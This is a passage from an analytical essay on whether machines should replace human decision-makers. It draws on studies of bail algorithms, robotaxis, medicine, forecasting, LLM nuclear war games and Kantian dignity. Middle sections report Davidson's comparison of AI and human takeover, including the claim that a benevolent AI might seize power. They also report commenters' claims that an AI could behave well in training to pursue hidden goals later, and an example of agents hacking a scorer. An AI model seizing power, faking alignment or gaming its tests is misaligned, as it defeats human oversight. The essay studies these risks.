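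Other evidence is worse for judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm in one US city, using data that start in October 2016 (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of that 90% chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, so they may have been using information that the algorithm lacked. Adelstein's complaint about amateurs who overrule Magnus Carlsen fits most of the judges in the study, but a court that banned overruling the algorithm would also lose the good decisions of the few who do it well.

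### Driving

Driving does not have the selective labels problem, because crashes can be observed whether a human or a machine is driving. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, compared its cars' record over more than 220 million driverless miles, through March 2026, with that of human drivers in the same areas. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any injury. It counts all crashes involving its cars, including those that other drivers caused.

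These are a company's figures about its own product, and the percentages don't show how few serious crashes there were. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer serious-injury crashes and 707 fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had. That implies about 48 serious crashes for human drivers over that distance and about three for Waymo's cars. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers might have caused only two or three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. That is too few to show whether a robotaxi fleet causes far fewer deaths than human drivers or somewhat more.

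An earlier Waymo paper, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*, broke down results from 56.7 million miles by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The safety benefit therefore extended to people outside the cars.

Outside checks of Waymo's safety results depend on Waymo's own data. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (eWeek, 2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, spent weeks analysing data from nearly 100 million miles and found 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that crash reports also go to federal authorities. These checks make it unlikely that the results were invented. But a doctor who reanalyses Waymo's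 data can't find crashes that are missing from it or choose a different set of human drivers for comparison.

The human benchmark covers ordinary traffic, which presumably includes drunk drivers and old cars. That is the right comparison if robotaxis replace a cross-section of ordinary driving, but it is too easy a standard if they replace sober taxi drivers in new cars with automatic emergency braking. Quartz also notes that the cars only travel on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures don't apply to a snowy mountain road. Even with those limits, driving is the best evidence that machines can cause less suffering than the people they replace.

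### Medicine

Ethan Goh and colleagues compared doctors, GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023), and doctors who used GPT-4 in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage each patient. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders marked the answers against a scheme that experts had written. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

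A year earlier, in a trial of diagnosis with 50 doctors, the same group had found that access to GPT-4 barely helped. Doctors who had it scored 76%, against 74% for those who didn't, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Perhaps the doctors who had it didn't know how to question it, or trusted their first impressions too much.

Newer models may well do better than GPT-4. But these trials measure scores on written cases, and someone had already chosen the facts in each case. On a ward, a doctor has to notice that a patient is confused or lying before anyone can type it in. The trials don't show how many patients would have recovered under each arrangement, which is what a utilitarian wants to know.

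### Forecasting

Forecasting tests a skill closer to the judgement that governments need. Metaculus (2026), a website where people predict events in politics, science and technology, launched a benchmark for AI forecasters in February. Its professional forecasters still outperformed AI at the time, but it projected that AI would overtake them in mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on its own benchmark. A 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters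 predicted events 60 days ahead.

AIs may win forecasting tournaments without having better judgement than people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such wins as more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. He attributes the AIs' success largely to effort. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and watched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. It can do a week of his research in half an hour. Few people would do that much research for a share of a $5,000 prize. A utilitarian needn't care whether a good forecast comes from insight or from tireless reading.

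Betting profits are weaker evidence because the news covers big winners and leaves out people who lose small stakes. One of Preseen's developers had an impressive run on the prediction market Kalshi, turning $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

A more serious limit is that tournaments mostly ask what will happen anyway. The formula for V(d) needs the probability of each outcome if a particular decider takes charge, and a government choosing a policy similarly needs to know what the policy would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as the chance of a market crash if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts who spoke to the blog thought AIs were still worse at these questions than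 the best superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose governments close schools mainly when an epidemic is already bad. Deaths will then be higher, on average, in places that close their schools, so a forecaster who is told only that a closure is coming should expect more deaths. A minister who read that forecast as advice would keep the schools open, when closing them might have saved lives. An AI could win every Metaculus Cup without learning to separate a policy's effects from the conditions that usually prompt it.

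### Are people and machines better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. This is disappointing because, if people and machines make different mistakes, a team of both should be able to beat either.

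Teams of people and machines usually do better than the people alone, as Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* points out, but they rarely do better than the person or the machine, whichever is better alone. Martech Zone wrongly reports the result as teams doing worse than "either working alone". In the hospital example, a team with a 4% error rate would make fewer errors than the doctors but still 100 more a year than the machine.

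Vaccaro and colleagues found that teaming people with AI led to gains when the people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while weaker ones reject good advice and accept bad advice. People can also fail to use advice at all. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants who saw an algorithm's prediction changed their own in just 7% of cases. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better on tasks that involved making something, such as writing a text, than on choosing between options.

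This supports Adelstein's view that human vetoes do harm once machines are better, but the result is only an average. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library's summary, so few of them can have involved systems like today's. Participants also had to use the arrangement the researchers gave them, which may not have been the best one.

Newer studies have mixed results. The doctors in the 2025 trial did about as well as the AI they were using, so adding a person made little difference. In Wisconsin, the judge did about as well with the score as without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used their data to look for the best rule for when to show the judge the score. Under the rule they found, the judge would see the score only for defendants with many risk factors, and the error rate would fall by just one percentage point. Dividing decisions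 between a person and a machine can't help much if the machine adds little to what the person already knows.

### Moral advice

A machine that predicts well could still have bad values, so some researchers have tested moral judgement directly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for its own advice on each, and 900 people rated the answers. The Decoder reports that the raters found the AI's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

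Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had found much the same in a smaller study. They showed 286 people ten pairs of moral evaluations, each pair with one by a human and one by an AI. According to The Psychologist, people tended to rate the AI's as more virtuous and intelligent. But the human evaluations came from university students, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the AI's style explains its higher ratings. That explanation is harder to believe when the AI is compared with Appiah, who writes for a living. However, he writes for newspaper readers, who may enjoy an argument more than a rater looking for sound advice does.

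These studies show that people like an AI's moral advice, which would make them more willing to follow it, but not that the advice is right. A forecaster loses points when a predicted event doesn't happen, even if the forecast convinced everyone. The moral advice in these studies was scored only by raters' approval, so advice that was convincing but wrong would still score well.

Approval is a particularly poor test for the errors that worry Adelstein, the ones most people share. If the same experiment had been run in 1800 in a town where most people approved of slavery, a kindly, well-organised defence of slavery would probably have beaten an abolitionist's angry letter. If most of today's raters are wrong about farm animals, an AI that shares their mistake will score better than one that corrects it. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot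 that people rate highly is doing what its training rewarded.

In principle, researchers could run a better test for utilitarians by giving some people the columnist's advice and others the AI's, then finding out a year later how everyone affected was doing. This would measure welfare rather than approval of the advice, but the researchers would need to agree on what welfare is and whether to count animals as well as people, for example when advice leads a family to stop eating pork. The test would not show whether AIs could make progress on those questions of moral philosophy.

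### Why politics is harder to test

People broadly agree on what counts as a bad result in driving, and they can see it straight away. A bail judge finds out within months whether a defendant came back, and a forecaster learns the answer on a fixed date. Bail decisions are unusually easy to check by legal standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose bail because missed court dates and new offences are fairly easy to verify, while it is hard to measure whether a legal opinion is correct or an award of damages is appropriate.

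High-level political decisions involve disputed goals, as the chess comparison showed, but they would be hard to test even if everyone shared the same goal, partly because they are so rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 3% and 5%, a researcher needs about 1,500 decisions from the machine and another 1,500 from people. No president makes 1,500 decisions about whether to go to war. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes in 220 million miles, but a government can't wait for three disasters to judge a machine that controls its nuclear weapons.

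The problem of selective labels is also worse in politics than in court. A country that goes to war never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed at peace, and researchers can't compare it with a more lenient government that was randomly assigned the same crisis. They can repeat a crisis as often as they like in war games, but players may take risks that they would avoid if lives were at stake. The effects of a new constitution can take decades to appear, and by then the machine that drafted it will be long out of date.

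Some parts of a political decision are easier to check than others. A finance minister could test an AI's forecasts for years, on questions such as whether unemployment will fall below some level by December, and learn how far to trust them. The minister could also introduce a job scheme in towns chosen at random and see whether the AI predicted its effects better than the ministry's economists did. But these tests wouldn't show whether the AI is good at deciding how much unemployment to accept for the sake of lower inflation.

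## Would machines be more peaceful than people?

A machine might cause less suffering than a human decision-maker because it has less desire to hurt anyone, as well as better judgement. People fight over status, take revenge and favour their own group, and evolution probably explains part of this. Engineers who design a mind have no obvious reason to give it the same urges. Without those urges, a machine might start fewer wars than a president even if it understood the world no better.

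### Dietrich's argument from evolution

The philosopher Eric Dietrich argues in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), and more fully in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, that people are bad to each other because of how they evolved. He sets aside people like Hitler, whose evil he thinks science can't yet explain, and asks why ordinary people so often lie, steal, discriminate and assault. He answers that evolution gave us strong preferences for our kin, our group and opportunities to mate, and that each of these can also lead us to treat others badly.

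For kin, he cites the finding that having a stepfather is the best predictor of child abuse. He compares this with male langur monkeys, which kill their predecessor's infants when they take over a troop. He argues that evolution encouraged cooperation within groups and, where groups competed, hostility towards outsiders. He also explains rape as an adaptation or a by-product of one, which other researchers have strongly disputed.

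Dietrich doubts that education can remove these tendencies. He accepts that people improve, and notes that every country has now outlawed slavery, but it took thousands of years and some people still practise it. He describes moral growth as a "Copernican turn", in which someone realises that they are not the centre of the universe and that other people's pain and hopes matter as their own do. A machine with no evolutionary past pulling it the other way could make this turn at once. He concludes that we have a duty to build such machines and then let humanity die out. That conclusion is about replacement, but his claim about the character of machines would support delegation too. (Derek Shiller, another philosopher who has defended replacement, likewise assumes that designers can leave out human vices.)

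But evolution also produced our better traits. Dietrich himself says that people are hardwired to be moral as well as immoral, and that competition between groups can produce altruism. So a mind without our evolutionary past would lack our sympathy as well as our cruelty, unless someone built sympathy in. Dietrich agrees that intelligence alone won't supply it, since there are plenty of intelligent evil people.

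He suggests two ways to get it. In the longer paper, he argues that any machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious, and would feel sympathy when it recognised that others matter. But a machine could recognise that others feel pain without caring, as a torturer does. In the magazine article, he suggests working out which algorithms govern the human mind and removing some of those that make us behave badly. This might preserve sympathy, but only if sympathy doesn't depend on the algorithms that are removed. The same mechanism may make parents devoted to their own child and indifferent to a stranger's.

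Developers have done neither. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up human vices without human genes, and a lot depends on what developers do with them next.

### What evolution, upbringing and training reward

Tom Davidson of Forethought asks in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) whether it would be worse for a person to use AI to take over the world or for an AI to take it over for itself. He calls the piece a rough research note and says he is unsure of the answer.

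He starts by comparing what shapes people with what shapes language models. Our ancestors often benefited from selfishness and cruelty when they could get away with it, so evolution favoured both. Upbringing corrects some of this, but parents and teachers can't read a child's thoughts or watch all the time, and people continue to benefit from subtle selfishness throughout life. A language model also starts with plenty of malice in its training data. Developers then repeatedly reward it for appearing kind, honest and helpful, and they can monitor its behaviour, and even its thinking, far more closely than anyone can monitor a child.

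Davidson concludes that future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. But he worries that as AIs become more capable than the people who grade them, those people may increasingly reward AIs for tricking them into thinking the AIs behaved well.

### The person and the AI that would seize power

Davidson's main correction to his own argument is that we should compare the kinds of people who would seize power with the kinds of AIs that would, because neither group would be a random sample of people or AIs in general.

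Even if the average AI would rule better than the average person, an AI that seized power could rule worse than a person who did. Suppose we score each possible ruler by how good a world they would create, using invented numbers. Of 1,000 AIs, 950 score 8 and 50 score −10, for an average of 7.1. Of 1,000 people, 900 score 3 and 100 score −2, for an average of 2.5. If only the worst of each group would seize power, the AI that took over would score −10 and the person −2. Davidson thinks something like this is possible because we know roughly how much human values vary and much less about how much AI values will.

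He then partly takes this back, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. A perfectly benevolent utilitarian AI might seize power because it expected to do more good with it than anyone else would. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make AIs accept human control, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give AIs good values. In the example, if half the AIs that seized power came from the good group, their average score would be −1, slightly better than the people's −2.

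Davidson also expects the people who would seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. Some might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. But many bad people mistreat others to get ahead, and a dictator who already had everything would have less reason to. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

The same correction applies when people hand over a decision voluntarily. They should compare whoever would otherwise have the job with the AI that a company or government would actually install. This comparison favors the AI in one way, because ambitious and ruthless people may be more likely to reach high office. But a government that wants a ruthless military planner can also have an AI designed to be ruthless.

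### Training for results

Davidson worries that his optimism fits chatbots better than the systems that will follow them. Developers are running out of internet text, so he expects them to train AIs increasingly on tasks where a computer can check whether the AI succeeded, such as programming, games and AI research. This would encourage drives to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid anything the task doesn't require. An AI with these drives needn't be cruel, but if it ran the world, it might fill much of the future with things that have no value to anyone.

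He expects the mix of training to depend on the job. An AI counsellor would get a lot of practice at kindness, while a logistics AI might get very little. A military planning system would probably be closer to the logistics AI. He suggests training AIs that write software in simulated companies, where they deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes get feedback on how well they treat them.

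In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns reward and preserves its chance to act on those goals later. If so, developers can't use good behaviour in training to tell whether an AI is kind or is waiting to pursue other goals. Another commenter objected that evolution didn't make people only selfish. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, and people often propose an even split. The same commenter said that people also talk more nicely than they act, and expected AIs to behave much as people do once they face similar incentives.

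Some commenters argued about whether an AI's kindness is real or a role. One said that Claude is a character created by an underlying system that could play a villain just as well. Another replied that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. This reply is reasonable for situations like those in training, but no AI has practised controlling the world.

The commenters also disagreed about whether a takeover by an AI or by a human dictator would be worse. One thought that an AI was much more likely to cause human extinction, because nearly everything people want, including being feared, requires other people. Another answered that a dictator might be just as happy with AI companions. Others feared human cruelty more, since people hurt each other out of spite, dogma and revenge, motives an AI might lack. Utilitarians who agreed about what each ruler would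 do could still disagree about which to prefer. A strict negative utilitarian would fear the cruel dictator more than a quick extinction, while a total utilitarian would count the happy lives that extinction prevents.

### War games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five language models from 2023 in charge of imaginary countries to see how often they would fight. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games.

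All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over a game, even when the game began without a conflict. The four models that developers had trained to be safe and helpful rarely took nuclear actions. These made up at most 0.21% of a model's actions in any scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without that training. The explanation it generated for one nuclear attack included "We have it! Let's use it," and about 7% of its actions were nuclear.

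This fits Davidson's account fairly well. The model trained only on text was the most violent, and the models that developers had rewarded for good behaviour were much less so. However, a model without that further training is also bad at following instructions, so some of its attacks may have been more random than aggressive.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played 48 games in teams. Three OpenAI models simulated such teams, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

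The models were sometimes more restrained than the experts. They were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon handle targeting. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what it did.

All of these models are now long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose their actions, so they could lie.

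At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in all but one of the games, or 95%. In 76%, the conflict escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases happened because the simulation randomly makes some actions more extreme than the player intended. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing.

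Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much calmer behavior. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models either threatened to use them or used them in 8% to 23% of answers.

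Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never chose a nuclear strike in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, but it used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games that had a deadline. The benchmark consisted of single questions, while Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns. Some of his scenarios also encouraged boldness by telling a leader that the opportunity might not come again. A model can seemingly be peaceful in one setting and not in another, so a government couldn't rely on single-question tests to predict how a model would behave in games like Payne's.

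Smaller changes can also alter what a model recommends. When Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options, the model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time on behalf of North Korea and 10% on behalf of the United States, although some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model advises a nuclear power after nine fixed rounds of escalation, and only the language changes. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

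Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games, so their studies can't show that models are more warlike than human leaders. Payne's 95% looks terrible given that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders risk their own lives and families, and people might also be more reckless in a game. Payne adds that 80 years is a short record, and that the taboo on nuclear weapons might have broken under enough pressure. The studies still count against the idea that a mind without human instincts will be peaceful by default.

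### Cooperation under competition

The prisoner's dilemma is a simpler test of peacefulness. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When they play repeatedly, they can reward cooperation and punish defection.

Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of this kind in 2025 with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Payne reports that the models behaved consistently over nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was catastrophic for them among hostile players. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible.

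These were evolutionary tournaments, in which success determines who plays later, and this suggests a weakness in Dietrich's argument. If companies and armies keep the models that win and drop the rest, competition could again favour the aggression that helped our ancestors win, though he may be right that a designed mind need not start out with it.

### Kind words and harmful actions

Adelstein and Davidson both take some comfort from how nice today's AIs are in conversation, but how AIs behave when they can act on their own is better evidence.

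In Payne's nuclear games, the leaders announced each move before making it, so their words can be compared with their actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. An opponent who judged Claude by its conduct in the calm early turns would have trusted it too much later.

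Gentle language didn't guarantee a peaceful outcome either. GPT-5.2 described one set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation's random element then turned them into full-scale nuclear war. But the rules of the game allowed lying, so we can't infer from these results how often an AI that discharges patients or sets taxes would deceive anyone.

An AI could also do harm without aggression, as Davidson's worry about training on automated tasks suggests. Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of some AI agents and rewards them only for their score. The agents might break into another company's computers to find out how the scoring works. They would be trying to do well on the test, without any anger or wish for revenge. Removing human vices would not prevent this harm, and a utilitarian counts it whether or not anyone intended it.

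### Can a peaceful decider cause more suffering?

Even a truly peaceful machine might not reduce suffering, because other decision-makers would react to it. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost all four games against other models. Its opponents learned that it wouldn't hit back hard and kept escalating. Nuclear weapons went unused in only one of the 21 games, which GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself. Neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. When GPT-5.2 showed the same restraint towards other models, it was mostly its opponents that used nuclear weapons.

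By utilitarian standards, GPT-5.2 might have been right to hold back even in games that it lost, because giving up territory may cause far less suffering than fighting a nuclear war over it. Whether restraint is best depends on how likely it makes an attack and how bad the attack would be.

Suppose a country can choose between two machines. One will never fight, and the country's neighbour knows this. There is a 20% chance that the neighbour invades, which would cause 1,000 units of suffering, so the expected suffering is 200 units. The other machine will defend the country. This lowers the chance of an invasion to 2%, but an invasion would then start a war that causes 5,000 units of suffering. The expected suffering is 100 units, half as much as with the machine that never fights.

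But if the second machine frightened the neighbour into attacking first, and the chance of war rose from 2% to 6%, the expected suffering would be 300 units and the machine that never fights would be the better choice. This is a real possibility, since opponents in Payne's games de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

What other countries choose also matters. If every country used a machine like the restrained GPT-5.2, they might all live in peace, as the two copies of it did. But each country might then be tempted to switch to a more ruthless machine and take advantage of the rest, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that wanted to minimise suffering would need to know how its neighbours and their machines would respond to the machine it chose.

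## Does human dignity require a human decision-maker?

A hospital might accept that a machine would send fewer patients home too early and still insist that a doctor decide, because it believes patients have a dignity that only another person can respect. The hospital would be rejecting the premise that a decision-maker should be judged only by how much suffering to expect from it.

### Kant's rule and the missing step

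In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. If something has a price, we can swap it for something of equal value and lose nothing, as when a hospital replaces a bed. A person has no equivalent, so the hospital can't make up for neglecting one patient by curing another.

Kant's rule is to treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time. A patient uses a doctor to get well, but the doctor has agreed to this and has purposes of her own that the patient must respect.

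Kant's rule against treating people merely as means limits how anyone may treat a patient, but it doesn't specify who should decide. Suppose a machine keeps a healthy woman in hospital without telling her why, because her blood is useful for treating others. The hospital would be using her merely as a means. But a ruthless doctor could do the same, and programmers could program a machine not to. Kant also thought we have a duty, though a less strict one, to promote other people's happiness. If neither the doctors nor the machine treat patients merely as means, his ethics gives the hospital some reason to choose the machine, which makes 200 fewer errors a year.

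To get from dignity to a human decider, the argument has to run like this:

1. Every person has dignity, and others must respect it.
2. Letting a machine make an important decision about someone fails to respect that person's dignity, or someone else's.
3. So a person must make such decisions.

Kant supplies the first premise. The second needs an argument of its own, and people have defended it in several ways.

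### Someone who grasps what is at stake

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, writes about decision-makers who already have duties to the person concerned, such as a doctor's to a patient or a judge's to a defendant. She thinks that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for that particular life. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". In her view, a machine can't do this, even if it reaches the same decision that human experts would have.

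Susienka relies on a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). Appraisal respect is a good opinion of how well someone does something, and people have to earn it. Recognition respect means giving what someone is proper weight when you decide what to do, and everyone can claim it just for being a person. A judge may have no appraisal respect for a burglar, but she still has to listen to his side.

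Under this definition, a machine may be able to show recognition respect. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* sums it up as "changing one's behaviour in consideration of some fact about a situation". A discharge program does that whenever it keeps a patient in hospital because his records show that he lives alone. Susienka needs a richer kind of respect, which she bases on shared vulnerability. A doctor will be a patient one day, and a judge can imagine prison, but an AI has no emotions, self-consciousness or human body. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) similarly treat respect as reciprocal, with each side recognising the other's authority to make moral demands. They think today's chatbots can't take part in this, and that people who treat a chatbot as if it could are acting in a way incompatible with their own dignity.

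Susienka also objects that a machine judges people by statistics. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes, and not a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. She overstates her case when she adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If 90% of patients with a certain blood result relapse within a week, that is an excellent reason to keep a patient with that result in hospital, and doctors also base their judgement on patients they have seen before. Her objection that the program considers only a few respects is stronger. But a program that misses something important about a patient is likely to be less accurate, and her argument is supposed to hold even when the machine is right.

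The hospital's managers could reply that they chose the machine out of respect. They studied the error rates because every patient matters, so they gave weight to the fact that patients are persons. Susienka thinks recognition fails when this weight is spread so widely across a community that nobody acknowledges giving it. She and the managers disagree about whether respect has to come from someone who has the individual patient in mind, or whether managers can show it to 10,000 patients at once through a good policy.

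Ordinary practice supports both of them. A vaccination schedule determines what happens to millions of children without anyone thinking about a particular child, and few parents find it insulting. A schedule that sent people to prison in the same way would horrify many of those parents. Perhaps people can more reasonably demand a human decision-maker when a decision condemns them than when it predicts how they will recover. If so, Susienka's argument is stronger for sentencing than for hospital discharges, and perhaps stronger still for decisions to kill.

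### Someone who can answer for it

If a doctor sends a patient home too early, the patient can ask her why. She can explain or apologise, and she can lose her licence. An apology from software that made the same mistake would be of little use to anyone. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine does harm and it is unclear whether its maker, owner or operator deserves the blame.

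But someone can answer for decisions without making each of them. A medical director already answers for junior doctors whose individual decisions she never sees, and she could answer for a machine in the same way. A law could also make the hospital compensate every patient the machine harms, regardless of fault. Nobody would deserve blame for some of these harms, but that is already true of many honest medical errors.

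A hospital or government can also meet the demand for an answerable person with very little human effort. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to read the hearing transcript and evidence in unemployment benefit cases and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if she agreed. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed, she would revise the document and the state agency would investigate the discrepancy, so disagreeing would make more work for both. Each ruling would carry the name of an answerable person who might have decided very little.

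Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in 2019 that people in this position can become "moral crumple zones". They absorb the blame for a system they only partly control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Susienka thinks someone should take responsibility for correct decisions as well as mistakes. A patient whose insurer rightly refuses to pay for a hopeless treatment has nobody to blame, but may still want to hear from a person who made the decision and stands by it.

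### A duty that people would give up

Susienka also argues that people diminish their own dignity when they stop making decisions. She thinks judges, doctors and citizens have a responsibility for one another, which they give up by handing decisions over. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy needs every mature person to take part in forming the values that people live by. He thought democracies start to break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility".

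Susienka also borrows a point from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society, any statement about what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. She mentions people who refused to obey the US Fugitive Slave Act and juries that acquit against the law. A machine that applied the Act with perfect accuracy would have sent every escaped slave back, but a judge who has to pronounce a cruel sentence on the person in front of him may start to doubt the law.

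Utilitarians can accept much of this, because it is partly a prediction that people will lose skills and that bad laws will last longer. But they would want evidence for the prediction and would look for the least harmful way to prevent the loss of skills. The hospitals could reserve 1,000 of their 10,000 decisions for doctors, to keep them in practice. At the error rates in the example, this would cause 20 extra errors a year, or 200 units of suffering, which is a tenth of the suffering the machine prevents.

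People also hand decisions to each other without seeming to lose any dignity. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, and citizens leave trials to judges. Susienka would say that these decisions stay among people who have obligations to one another. That is true, but it doesn't show that giving up a decision degrades a person. It shows only that what happens to the decision afterwards may matter.

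Hall's slaughterhouse example needs an argument about dignity, or one about who is accountable for the killing. Kant did not think that cattle have dignity, so Hall can't use Kant to argue that the animal deserves a human killer.

### The Catholic version

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI by two departments of the Holy See, bases dignity on the belief that God created human beings in his image. On this view, dignity doesn't depend on skill or intelligence, so an unconscious patient has as much of it as anyone else. The note describes only human beings as moral agents, who can listen to conscience, act freely and accept the consequences. It quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities" whereas people can decide in their hearts.

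The Vatican welcomes AI that helps doctors with diagnosis, but holds that decisions about patients' treatment "should never be delegated to AI". This presumably includes the decision to send someone home. It also says that nobody may violate human dignity for the sake of efficiency. It is milder about social and economic decisions, where it urges caution about letting algorithms judge people by their past behaviour. It worries that such judgements will leave no room for mercy, or for the hope that people can change.

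The reason given for the medical ban is that doctors are accountable for their patients and must use all their skill and intelligence to make well-reasoned choices. By itself this doesn't support a ban, because a doctor who used all her intelligence might well defer to the machine if it gets more discharges right. The ban makes more sense together with the Vatican's view of conscience, on which a machine picks options but never really decides. Someone who isn't religious can agree that machines have no conscience, but will still ask why choosing the right day to send a patient home requires one.

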